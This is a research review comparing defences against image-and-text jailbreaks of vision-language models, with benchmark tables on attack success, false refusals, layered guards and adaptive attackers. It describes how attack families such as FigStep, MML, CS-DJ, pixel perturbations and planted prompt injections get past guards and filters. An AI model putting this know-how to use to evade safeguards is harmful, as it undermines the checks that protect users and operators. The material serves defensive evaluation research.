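Weng and colleagues tested four defences with 200 harmful requests: safety fine-tuning on VLGuard, JailGuard, CIDER and AdaShield. They ran all of them on four models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL and the 7-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4. Averaging the published results for these four gives the following success rates, judged by the HarmBench classifier:

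| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield, fixed | AdaShield, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 31.3% | 8.5% | 17.8% | – | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 25.3% | 7.5% | 15.3% | – | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| HADES | 27.0% | 2.9% | 16.4% | – | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| VisualAdv | 32.4% | 3.0% | 23.3% | 5.4% | – | – |
| ImgJP | 37.4% | 2.3% | 22.4% | 2.8% | – | – |
| AttackVLM | 34.8% | 0.8% | 20.5% | – | – | – |

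Weng and colleagues tested CIDER only against pixel perturbations and AdaShield only against attacks that put the request in the image. Each defence did well, but these tests don't show whether it would also work against the other kind of attack.

They rank VLGuard among the top two defences for every attack, counting the two versions of AdaShield as one defence. Both versions did better than VLGuard against FigStep and MM-SafetyBench on the four shared models. Against VisualAdv and ImgJP, VLGuard did slightly better than CIDER, a defence designed for such attacks.

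VLGuard's strong results against pixel attacks in *MMJ-Bench* are limited evidence that safety fine-tuning protects against perturbed images. These attacks leave the harmful request in the typed text, and the perturbations added nothing on average. When a blank image replaced the perturbed one, 38.9% of requests succeeded on the same four models, more than with any of the pixel attacks. VLGuard probably taught the models to refuse openly harmful text when an image accompanies it, which is useful but may not help against an effective perturbation. CIDER's results have a similar limit.

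The perturbations were probably weak mainly because Weng and colleagues prepared many of the images on other models. InstructBLIP was an exception, with the attack success rate rising from 10.5% with a blank image to between 27% and 48% with perturbed ones. CIDER lowered the rates for VisualAdv and ImgJP to 5% or less. They did not fine-tune InstructBLIP on VLGuard, so their most informative model for pixel attacks provides no evidence about safety fine-tuning.

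The averages also hide large differences between models. After training on VLGuard, both LLaVA models resisted every attack in the benchmark. Qwen-VL hardly improved against attacks that use text in images, with FigStep's success rate falling only from 42% to 33%. AdaShield's fixed warning stopped all HADES attacks on LLaVA-1.5 but raised their success rate on Qwen-VL from 11% to 16%.

JailGuard is the only detector that Weng and colleagues ran on every attack, and its effect was similar across attack types. It reduced attack success by about 40% for the three text-in-image attacks and by 28% to 41% for the pixel attacks. Weng and colleagues rotated each image by a random angle of up to 180 degrees, which could make written words unreadable to these older models. Because JailGuard depends on refusals, it detected 79.5% of FigStep images with Qwen-VL, which Weng and colleagues consider the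 best-aligned of the six models, but only 26.5% with LLaVA-1.5.

### What the defences cost on ordinary questions

Weng and colleagues measured the effect on harmless use with MM-Vet, the set of ordinary questions about images. Scores here are out of 100:

| Model | No defence | VLGuard | JailGuard | CIDER | AdaShield, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 30.6 | 30.7 | 28.5 | 19.1 | 15.2 |
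| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 26.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2 | 50.4 | 24.6 | 29.2 | 49.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 26.1 | – | 17.9 | 12.7 | 29.9 |
| MiniGPT-4, 7 billion parameters | 22.7 | 20.2 | 4.4 | 13.0 | 20.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, 13 billion parameters | 19.7 | – | 4.9 | 16.1 | 24.7 |

The two detectors lowered the score of every model. JailGuard reduced LLaVA-1.5's score by only two points but halved Qwen-VL's and left the MiniGPT-4 models almost useless. It caught relatively few attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and many on Qwen-VL, so part of its success on Qwen-VL may come from flagging more inputs.

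Weng and colleagues write that AdaShield's adaptive version has "minimal to positive impact" on ordinary performance, but in their own tests LLaVA-1.5's score fell by half. AdaShield's developers had found almost no loss on a larger version of LLaVA-1.5. The results may differ because the two teams' collections of stored requests matched ordinary questions at different rates. Other models' scores rose, including LLaVA-1.6's by almost seven points. A warning about harmful content has no obvious way to cause such gains, which suggests that the scores vary for reasons unrelated to safety.

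VLGuard appears to barely reduce general performance in this table, but MM-Vet would not detect the false refusals that Chen, Yao and colleagues caused by rewording harmless requests.

Defences can also add processing time. In one set of runs by Nutfullin and colleagues, a defence that asks the model about five noisy copies of each image took 5.5 to 12.8 times as long as running the model without a defence.

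### Thirteen defences on GPT-4o

Jia and colleagues report some of the results missing from *MMJ-Bench*. They tested thirteen defences on GPT-4o against FigStep and three attacks that disguise the request. HIMRD divides the request between image and text, MML encodes it, and CS-DJ surrounds it with a distracting layout. The table shows the attack success rate with eleven of the defences and, in brackets, the relative reduction. For example, CIDER lowers the success rate of CS-DJ from 23.00% to 3.20%, a relative reduction of (23.00 − 3.20) / 23.00 = 86%.

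| Defence | Checks or changes | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.00% | 9.67% | 56.60% | 12.87% |
| CIDER | Input | 3.20% (86%) | 9.20% (5%) | 55.47% (2%) | 10.13% (21%) |
| JailGuard | Input | 3.13% (86%) | 9.13% (6%) | 56.13% (1%) | 10.07% (22%) |
| UniGuard | Input | 3.53% (85%) | 6.33% (35%) | 49.53% (12%) | 3.87% (70%) |
| AdaShield, fixed | Input | 9.07% (61%) | 1.27% (87%) | 37.93% (33%) | 1.40% (89%) |
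| ECSO | Answer, then input | 13.20% (43%) | 8.27% (14%) | 27.47% (51%) | 5.67% (56%) |
| QGuard | Input | 18.67% (19%) | 2.60% (73%) | 0.13% (>99%) | 1.13% (91%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | Input | 21.60% (6%) | 9.40% (3%) | 55.67% (2%) | 1.27% (90%) |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Input | 19.07% (17%) | 8.47% (12%) | 55.60% (2%) | 3.00% (77%) |
| MLLM-Protector | Answer | 14.87% (35%) | 4.60% (52%) | 0.27% (>99%) | 3.73% (71%) |
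| Llama Guard 3 | Answer | 18.40% (20%) | 8.53% (12%) | 19.93% (65%) | 7.60% (41%) |
| ShieldLM | Answer | 21.07% (8%) | 9.07% (6%) | 56.27% (1%) | 7.20% (44%) |

No defence worked well against all four attacks. AdaShield came closest, but more than a third of MML attacks still succeeded against it. QGuard did better against MML but remained vulnerable to CS-DJ, while CIDER did better against CS-DJ but gave almost no protection from MML.

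A defence's results seem to depend more on what it can recognise than on whether it checks the input or the answer. Only QGuard, which screens inputs, and MLLM-Protector, which screens answers, nearly eliminated MML attacks. CIDER and Llama Guard 4 also screen inputs, and ShieldLM also screens answers, but all three barely affected MML attacks.

The FigStep results should be read cautiously because GPT-4o already refused most of those requests without a defence. The published percentages fit a test of 1,500 requests, in which case about 145 FigStep attacks succeeded without a defence and CIDER stopped seven of them. The requests that GPT-4o did not refuse were probably hard to recognise as harmful. That could explain why GuardReasoner-VL reduced FigStep's success by only 12% here but blocked 99 of 100 written requests in Zhang, Guan and colleagues' test. However, AdaShield stopped 87% of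 the FigStep attacks that succeeded without a defence.

The reductions of about 85% on CS-DJ are harder to explain. CIDER and JailGuard detect inputs that change abnormally under denoising or alteration, but CS-DJ does not depend on faint pixel changes. They may be flagging its crowded layout as abnormal, and the same may be true of QGuard and MML. If so, the best results in the table partly reflect a tendency to flag unusual inputs, whether or not they are harmful. The tables of defended models can't be used to check this because they report only attack success rates and include no harmless inputs.

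JailGuard contrasts most clearly with *MMJ-Bench*. It stopped roughly 40% of the FigStep attacks that otherwise succeeded on the older models and 6% of those on GPT-4o. This fits the expectation that JailGuard would work less well against written requests as models got better at reading, although the small number of successful attacks on GPT-4o may also contribute to the difference.

### Where the text and tables differ

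Jia and colleagues' text does not always match their tables. They describe attack success rates as consistently low with ShieldLM and Llama Guard 3, at about 8% to 21%, but 56.27% of MML attacks succeeded with ShieldLM. They conclude that input defences are less reliable against MML, but QGuard, an input defence, had the lowest attack success rate of all. Their lists of the best input defences also leave out CIDER for CS-DJ and QGuard for FigStep, although both came second.

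The most consequential mismatch concerns safety fine-tuning. In the text, VLGuard raises MML's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 0.93% to 1.73%, but in the table the rise is from 0.67% to 1.13%. Jia and colleagues take the increase as a sign that fine-tuning can create new weaknesses. If the test used 1,500 requests, the table's figures correspond to 10 and 17 successful attacks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There appears to be no version later than December 2025 that corrects these errors.

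In the same table, VLGuard lowered HIMRD's success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 20.20% to 1.20%, and CoCA, which amplifies the effect of a safety instruction, lowered it to 0.33%. So both defences also worked against HIMRD's divided requests. The results for CS-DJ don't show whether the defences work against that attack, because it never succeeded on the undefended model. LLaVA-1.5 probably could not follow the CS-DJ prompts.

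### Guards tested on harmless lookalikes

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) includes the kind of test on harmless inputs that *OmniSafeBench-MM* lacks. It compares 15 models used as guards, some of them general models and others trained for the task. The inputs include attacks, ordinary questions, and harmless images paired with typed instructions that usually accompany attack images. The table shows the share of inputs that five of the guards flagged. In SIUO, the image and the text are each safe alone but harmful together.

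| Guard | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MML | SIUO | Ordinary image questions | Harmless images with attack-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% | 93% | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 90% | 70% | 95% | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| MultiGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 51% | 0% | 84% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95% | 93% | 67% | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 77% | 35% | 9% | 8% | 3% | 3% |

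MultiGuard classified the attacks and ordinary questions almost perfectly, apart from SIUO, but it also flagged 84% of the harmless images with attack-like wording. When the researchers replaced the contents of unsafe image-and-text inputs with blanks, it still flagged 79% of them. It seems to respond to the format of known attacks more than to their harmful content. OmniGuard-7B rarely made this mistake, but it missed most attacks other than FigStep.

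Training a guard on attacks can produce the same behaviour. Fine-tuning Qwen3-Omni-30B raised the share of MML attacks it caught from 21% to 63%, but also raised its false alarm rate on the harmless lookalikes from 25% to 47%. Bai and colleagues, who built the guard *SingGuard*, warn that guards trained on jailbreak templates can score very highly on jailbreak benchmarks, so an average score may hide overfitting.

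MML and SIUO both belong to the split-intent family, but a defence's success against one does not predict its success against the other. A fine-tuned version of MiniCPM-o-4.5 caught 94% of MML attacks but only 17% of SIUO inputs. Llama Guard 4 similarly had opposite results for HIMRD and MML on GPT-4o.

### How far the results apply to newer models

The models in *MMJ-Bench* date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones have different weaknesses. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models without added defences, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. It combined 272 harmful goals with six ways of framing the request and five kinds of picture, and presented each instruction both as typed text and as text in an image. Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time and those in images 40.6%. Misreading explains little of the difference, because the rates were 50.9%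 and 42.3% for inputs that the models had understood.

That fits ECSO's small effect on newer models, but individual models varied widely around the average. The two forms of instruction differed by about 34 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and by less than one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The study also found that a picture of an authorisation document raised attack success from 34.8% without an image to 47.7%, while a blank image raised it only to 37.0%. Neither of the two defence benchmarks isolates this effect. Such a document contains no harmful request for text recognition to detect and no perturbation for denoising to remove. A guard would have to judge whether the apparent permission makes the request acceptable.

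Comparisons of defences on newer models are still narrow. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* tests AdaShield, ECSO and its own defence, which inserts harmless content when an input looks risky. Its own defence lowered FigStep's success rate from 28.0% to 10.5% on Qwen3-VL-2B and from 17.5% to 5.8% on Kimi-VL, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.3 points on each model. The paper also tested this defence on perturbation-based attacks, so the results suggest some transfer between kinds of attack. The check for risk seems important, because inserting harmless content every time left FigStep's success rate on Qwen3-VL-2B at 20.5% and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by 1.8 points.

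The choice of model can also change which defence is best. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a simple instruction to ignore the image with several ways of correcting a model's internal signals. Removing the average shift that an image causes in those signals gave the best balance of refusals and ordinary performance on LLaVA-1.5 and Pixtral-12B. The simple instruction did better on Qwen2.5-VL, and a correction derived from specific attacks did best on Qwen2-VL-2B. A ranking of defences on one model is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank on another, even within a single type of defence.

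### Which expected matches hold

The hypothesis from the start was that a defence works on the family whose mechanism it targets and does little elsewhere, except when it inspects the answer. The comparisons support only part of it:

| Defence | Expected match | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Confirmed for pixel perturbation, on older models and mostly weak attacks | Little effect on FigStep and MML, as expected; unexpectedly large effect on CS-DJ |
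| AdaShield | Confirmed for text in images | Unexpectedly large effect on HIMRD; no test on pixel perturbation |
| VLGuard | Confirmed for text in images on LLaVA, weak on Qwen-VL | Unexpectedly large effect on HIMRD; apparent effect on pixel attacks |
| Guards that read image and text | Confirmed for HIMRD with three guards; fails for MML with two of them | Almost all written requests blocked in one test; on GPT-4o, FigStep's success cut by 73% with QGuard but by 12% or less with the other two |
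| Guards that read the answer | Should work on any harmful answer; MLLM-Protector mostly does, ShieldLM does not | – |

AdaShield and VLGuard are the clearest counterexamples to the hypothesis, since both helped against divided requests although neither was designed mainly for them. Both make the model itself more inclined to refuse, and the model combines image and text before it answers. CIDER looks for a trace that one kind of attack leaves in the image, and it missed attacks without that trace. A defence therefore seems more likely to work across jailbreak families if it changes how the model responds to harm than if it recognises a feature of the input. MML is the main exception, because AdaShield's warning and most guards did not reliably handle encoded requests.

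This pattern applies only to jailbreaks. Neither benchmark includes a hardened encoder, and neither includes visual prompt injection or backdoors, where the model may have nothing to refuse. JailGuard detected almost none of the instructions planted on web pages, which is one of the few direct results on whether a defence used against jailbreaks also works against prompt injection. These comparisons don't test AdaShield on strong pixel perturbations, VLGuard on planted instructions or hardened encoders on divided requests, and they use attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

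## Combining defences, and attackers who know them

No single defence worked well against all four attacks on GPT-4o, so an operator might combine two that fail against different attacks. An attack would then have to get past both. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, CIDER stopped most CS-DJ attacks but almost no MML attacks, while QGuard did the reverse.

### What two complementary defences could achieve

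Suppose CIDER and QGuard each inspect the original input, and the operator blocks it if either flags it. Their order then makes no difference. Any attack that gets past the pair would also get past each defence alone, so the attack success rate against the pair cannot exceed the lower of the two single rates. This upper limit is 3.20% for CS-DJ, 2.60% for FigStep, 0.13% for MML and 1.13% for HIMRD.

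These are upper limits for the attacks that Jia and colleagues ran. They tested each defence alone, so the rates for the pair could be lower if the two defences miss different inputs. On FigStep the rate could be only slightly lower, because CIDER alone reduced the attack's success rate by just 0.47 percentage points. If the model and defences behave the same way each time, the pair would still let through at least 2.60 − 0.47 = 2.13% of attacks.

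An attacker can also try all four attacks on the same request. If the four tests used the same requests, the limit becomes the sum of the four rates, about 7.1%. None of these limits applies to an attacker who designs a new input to get past both defences.

### False alarms, delay and expense

A system that blocks an input whenever either of two defences flags it also blocks every harmless input that either one wrongly flags. These false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a guard detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the guard detects 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless inputs, or 1,998. Of its 2,093 alarms, 95 are for real attacks, or about 4.5%.

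The table adds a second guard with the same error rates and assumes that the two make their errors independently:

| Rule for blocking | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Harmless inputs blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Two guards, either objects | 99.75 | 3,956 | 2.5% |
| Two guards, both object | 90.25 | 40 | 69% |

If the system blocks an input when either guard flags it, adding the second guard catches about five more attacks but also blocks almost 2,000 more harmless inputs. Requiring both guards to flag an input nearly eliminates false alarms, but an attacker then needs to fool only one guard. An operator could send inputs flagged by either guard to a slower check instead of refusing them, which makes each false alarm less harmful but adds delay.

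### Combinations tested on text models

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defences on text-only models. They considered guards that screen the request, changes to the prompt and guards that screen the answer. An operator can add all of these without access to the model's weights.

The researchers first ran 19 attacks on six undefended models and kept five effective ones. They then measured how much 15 defences and their combinations lowered the quality of ordinary answers, and dropped those that did the most damage. They tested the remaining defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then combined the best defences from different stages. An attack could make between 5 and 80 attempts per request, depending on its type, and counted as successful if any attempt worked.

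The table shows four of the combinations. The reduction is relative to each attack's success without a defence, averaged over the five attacks and two models.

| Guards on the request | Safety reminder in the prompt | Guards on the answer | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | No | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
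| Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | No | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.5 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Yes | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.2 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | Yes | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 98.2% | −14.3% | 2.0 s |

The second row looks like the best compromise for most uses. The third row's extra layers remove about half of the remaining attacks but add 1.7 seconds to each answer. Luo and Han also tried the first three combinations on two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with mostly new requests. The third combination reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 96.3% on Gemini, where one attack still succeeded 16.5% of the time. It also blocked about 8% of harmless XSTest questions, none of which the models refused without a defence.

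How much a second stage helped depended on the attack. On Vicuna, the ReNeLLM attack succeeded for 48% of requests against the two request guards in the second row, 11% against the two answer guards, and 4% against all four. Another attack, SequentialBreak, succeeded for 19% against the request guards and 56% against the answer guards, but still for 20% against all four. The answer guards evidently missed nearly all the SequentialBreak requests that got past the request guards.

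**Adding a defence layer can make some attacks more successful.** Putting the safety reminder in front of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard left the average reduction in attack success at 83.7%, while the loss of answer quality grew from 7.4% to 9.2%. The effect varied by attack. On GPT-3.5, the reminder lowered one attack's success rate from 11% to 2% and raised another's from 9% to 15%. Such increases are possible because a layer that rewrites the prompt changes how the model answers. A layer that only blocks cannot make a fixed attack more successful.

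The order of combined defences matters for the same reason. Putting worked examples of refusals before a safety reminder reduced attack success by 30.5%, compared with 21.9% when the reminder came first.

Luo and Han chose their attacks for success on undefended models, so the set may omit attacks that work well against a particular defence. They also acknowledge that choosing the best defences at each stage separately can miss a pair that works well only together.

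### Combinations tested on images and text

The closest multimodal equivalent is older and uses weaker models. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested 28 defences and combinations on LLaVA-1.5. They left out separate guard models and studied methods that change the model or its input, such as safety prompts, fine-tuning and captions. The table shows some of their results for the 7-billion-parameter version:

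| Test set | Defence | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | None | 6% | 2% |
| | Worked examples in the prompt | 15% | 3% |
| | Safety fine-tuning | 20% | 5% |
| | Examples and fine-tuning | 60% | 10% |
| | Reminder to be responsible | 12% | 4% |
| | Caption in place of the image | 16% | 5% |
| | Reminder and caption | 96% | 75% |
| MOSSBench | Analysis of the user's intention | 20% | 1% |
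| | Safety fine-tuning | 50% | 12% |
| | Intention analysis and fine-tuning | 43% | 22% |

Two independent filters that stop 15% and 20% of attacks would together stop 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. The examples and fine-tuning together stopped 60%. Both make the model more inclined to refuse, and it probably refused many requests only when both were used. The combination also separated harmful from harmless requests better than fine-tuning alone, raising d′ from about 0.8 to 1.5.

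The same effect can also block harmless requests. Alone, the reminder and the caption each led to few refusals of harmless requests, but together they made the model refuse three quarters of them. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the same pair stopped 60% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, so an operator cannot assume that a combination will behave the same way even in a larger version of the same model.

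With intention analysis added to fine-tuning on MOSSBench, the model stopped fewer harmful requests than with fine-tuning alone and refused almost twice as many harmless ones.

A newer study, *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does include guard models. It argues that guards fail because they cannot judge a request they cannot read. The study tested five guards with two vision-language models against eleven attacks that encode a request in text or put it into an image. Before the guard ran, the vision-language model transcribed the image and restated the request in plain words. A further layer made the guard check the transcription as well as the restatement.

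A request counts as broken if any of the eleven attacks succeeds, because a real attacker can choose whichever works. Against the best guard on each model, the average attack succeeded 17% to 20% of the time, but an attacker who chose the right attack for each request could break 66% of requests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 82% on InternVL3-8B. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Doubling the number of altered copies in SemanticSmooth, a defence that rewords the request several times and takes a vote, lowered the average from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the share of broken requests from 81% to 83%.

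Among single guards with all the added layers, WildGuard on Qwen2.5-VL did best, with attacks succeeding on 43% of requests. Combining this layered system with SemanticSmooth reduced that to 30%. The two defences failed on largely different requests, which is the best direct multimodal evidence for combining different kinds of defence. However, this evidence comes from one guard and one model, and Zhang and colleagues describe the tests as exploratory.

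The combination also refused 84% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The undefended model already refused 26% of them, and ordinary users would make requests that are easier to recognise as harmless, but few operators could accept such a high refusal rate. SemanticSmooth barely raised the rate, since WildGuard and the other layers refused 83% without it.

The restatement layer made Llama Guard 3 less effective and raised the share of successful attacks on Qwen2.5-VL from 66% to 78%. Llama Guard 3 had blocked 94% of requests disguised as computer code, but it blocked only 21% after the model restated them in plain words. When the guard checked the original text as well, the share of successful attacks fell to 49%. A layer that rewrites an input can therefore remove evidence that a later layer needs, so it is safer to give the guard both versions.

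### Why layers fail together

The benefit of a second layer depends on how often it fails on the same inputs as the first. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that get past two layers separately, and ρ the correlation between their failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that gets past both as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two layers of defence each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, 5.5% get past both. If it is 1, the second layer adds nothing and 10% still get through.

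Layers that rely on the same signal are likely to fail on the same attacks, and an attacker who finds a way to remove that signal defeats them all at once. CIDER and JailGuard both alter the image and check for abnormal changes, so a perturbation that survives such alterations could pass both. Two guard models trained on similar examples may also miss the same disguise.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, a text model, worked together: two filters that look for unnatural text, a guard model, two detectors that read the model's internal signals, a safety prompt, and a vote over altered copies of the request. Their attacker knew each safeguard and searched for requests that would get past it. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on 74 of 100 harmful requests. The guard model lowered this to 3 and the vote to 65, while the other five safeguards made no clear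 difference.

They then attacked the assembled system. Together, the six safeguards other than the guard let through 57% of requests. If only the requests that had beaten every safeguard separately had got through, the figure would have been 47%. Four pairs they tested did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair. All seven together let through 2.3%, too close to the 3% that the guard let through alone to show an improvement.

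The effect on harmless requests was much larger. The guard alone left 26% of one set unanswered, and the full system left 83% unanswered. The full system would have left 60% unanswered if it had refused only the requests that at least one safeguard refused alone. It also refused 23 requests that no safeguard refused alone, probably because the safety prompt and the vote change how the model responds and so affect each other. On a second set of harmless requests, chosen because models often refuse them, the system refused 398 of 400.

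Some requests are easy to get answered, and even quite different defences tend to fail on them. This may explain more of these correlated failures than shared signals do. Across two separate runs of the attack on the undefended model, the correlation in which requests succeeded was 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Among pairs that did not include the guard, controlling for how easily each request succeeded without a defence removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards. Choosing defences with different mechanisms is therefore sensible, but they may still fail on the same requests.

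### When the attacker adapts

A weak defence can look complete when it is tested only against a fixed attack. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one text filter blocked every request that ended in a standard string of odd characters, but none that the attacker had written in fluent sentences.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven defences for text agents that read outside data such as emails and web pages. The defences included warnings, classifiers and special training. The researchers tested them first against fixed instructions planted in the data, then against adaptive attacks, which responded to the agent's behaviour. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the most effective attack on each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B,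 the average was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks.

Part of the increase may come from the choice of test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases. Running the adaptive ones on every case would have taken too many resources, so they ran on a subset of 40 that He and colleagues call vulnerable. Running both kinds of attack on the same cases would give a better estimate of the increase. Still, some defences that looked strong against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

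He and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the defences check whether outside text resembles a known attack, when they should check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task. An attacker can keep rewording the planted instruction but cannot change what the user asked for.

Developers often train models on only a few types of attack, and even an automated attacker tends to repeat the first approach that works. When He and colleagues added such automatically generated attacks to a model's training data, the success rate of one unfamiliar type of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The model had apparently learned to resist a few patterns rather than planted instructions in general.

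Their own defence uses a more varied set of attacks to train the agent to check each action against the user's task. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time on either model, and the average success rates were 2.9% and 3.8%. This is encouraging, but the same team designed the defence and ran the tests, so an outside attacker might do better. He and colleagues note that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that adaptive attacks can invalidate results from tests with fixed attacks.

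Multimodal evidence supports the same conclusion, but there is much less of it. On AdaptiveVPI, pop-ups that the attacker revised in response to the defence succeeded more often than fixed ones. Zhang and colleagues also wrote three attacks specifically to target their own layered system. The versions that best avoided its checks were weak even against an undefended model, so evading the defence made the attacks less effective. But an attacker who could learn from the system's responses succeeded 5.4 times as often as one who could not. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their system resists adaptive attacks in general.

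### What a fair test of a multimodal defence needs

A defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works. In the attacker model used by He and colleagues, the attacker knows every technical detail except secret credentials. This is a reasonable standard because attackers can often download the same guard models or learn a defence's design from a paper. The test should also cover the complete system, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that testing each layer separately can overestimate the protection.

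A test of a vision-language model's defences must let the attacker change the image, the text or both. If the test includes pixel perturbations, researchers need to prepare them with the defence in place. T-VSS, the method that corrects an encoder's vectors, lost most of its benefit once attackers took it into account. Researchers should also test written requests, split requests and, for agents, planted instructions, or state which attacks they leave out. Zhang and colleagues, for example, exclude pixel perturbations.

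**Counting successes.** The test should count a request as broken if any permitted attack succeeds, and give attackers the same number of attempts against each defence being compared. Luo and Han set the number in advance for each type of attack. Repeated runs also matter because results can change between them. On Llama-2, two of Alotaibi and Ahmed's runs supported a conclusion about how safeguards fail together, but a third contradicted it.

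Researchers should also run the same inputs through the undefended model to check that the defence does something. When Alotaibi and Ahmed did this with 800 attack prompts, four of the seven safeguards blocked at most 30 and otherwise passed on the model's own answer. From failure rates alone, these four would have seemed to share a weakness, when in fact they were hardly acting at all.

To test whether a defence interferes with harmless use of a chatbot, the test needs ordinary questions and harmless inputs that resemble attacks, such as a photographed page of text or a scrambled puzzle. For an agent, the test needs to measure how often it completes the user's task with and without an attack, as He and colleagues do. An agent that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious email would have a low attack success rate, but anyone who can email it could stop it from working.

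Testing a defence against adaptive attacks takes far more computation than replaying stored images, because the attacks need many queries and must search through a large model and several guards. That probably explains why most comparisons of multimodal defences still use fixed attacks. Researchers with a limited budget could test fewer defences against adaptive attacks, since testing many defences against old attacks doesn't show which would survive a new one.

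### Raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can reply that a defence need not stop every attack to be useful. Locks and spam filters are imperfect, but they deter people unwilling to make much effort. Luo and Han limit the number of attempts in their tests partly because real attackers pay for each query and risk detection if they send many suspicious ones.

Suppose a defence lowers the chance of success from 50% to 2% per attempt, and attempts are independent. The attacker then needs 50 attempts on average instead of 2. If the operator suspends an account after ten suspicious requests, the chance of at least one success before suspension falls from 99.9% to

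1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

An operator who monitors accounts could therefore get real protection from a defence that would fail against unlimited attempts. But an attacker who opens new accounts to make 200 attempts would still have a 98% chance of success.

The assumption that attempts are independent also makes defences look stronger than they are, because an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. If the guard is an open model, the attacker can practise on a private copy without alerting anyone, then send only the most promising inputs. Once an attack works, other people may be able to reuse it with almost no effort. Many AdaptiveVPI pop-ups designed against one model, for example, also worked on others.

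A defence that makes one attack harder may not do the same for others. The guard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study held one attacker to a 3% success rate, but a different attacker succeeded 19% of the time with one thirtieth of the search budget. An operator who had tested only the first attacker would have greatly overestimated the effort needed to get past the guard.

The argument from cost is strongest when an attacker needs many successes, as with mass-produced abusive text, because every extra attempt adds to the expense. It is weakest when one success is enough, as when an agent can transfer money and a single planted instruction that gets through could empty an account. A fixed limit on transfers would then protect the user better than another detector that makes the attack take longer.
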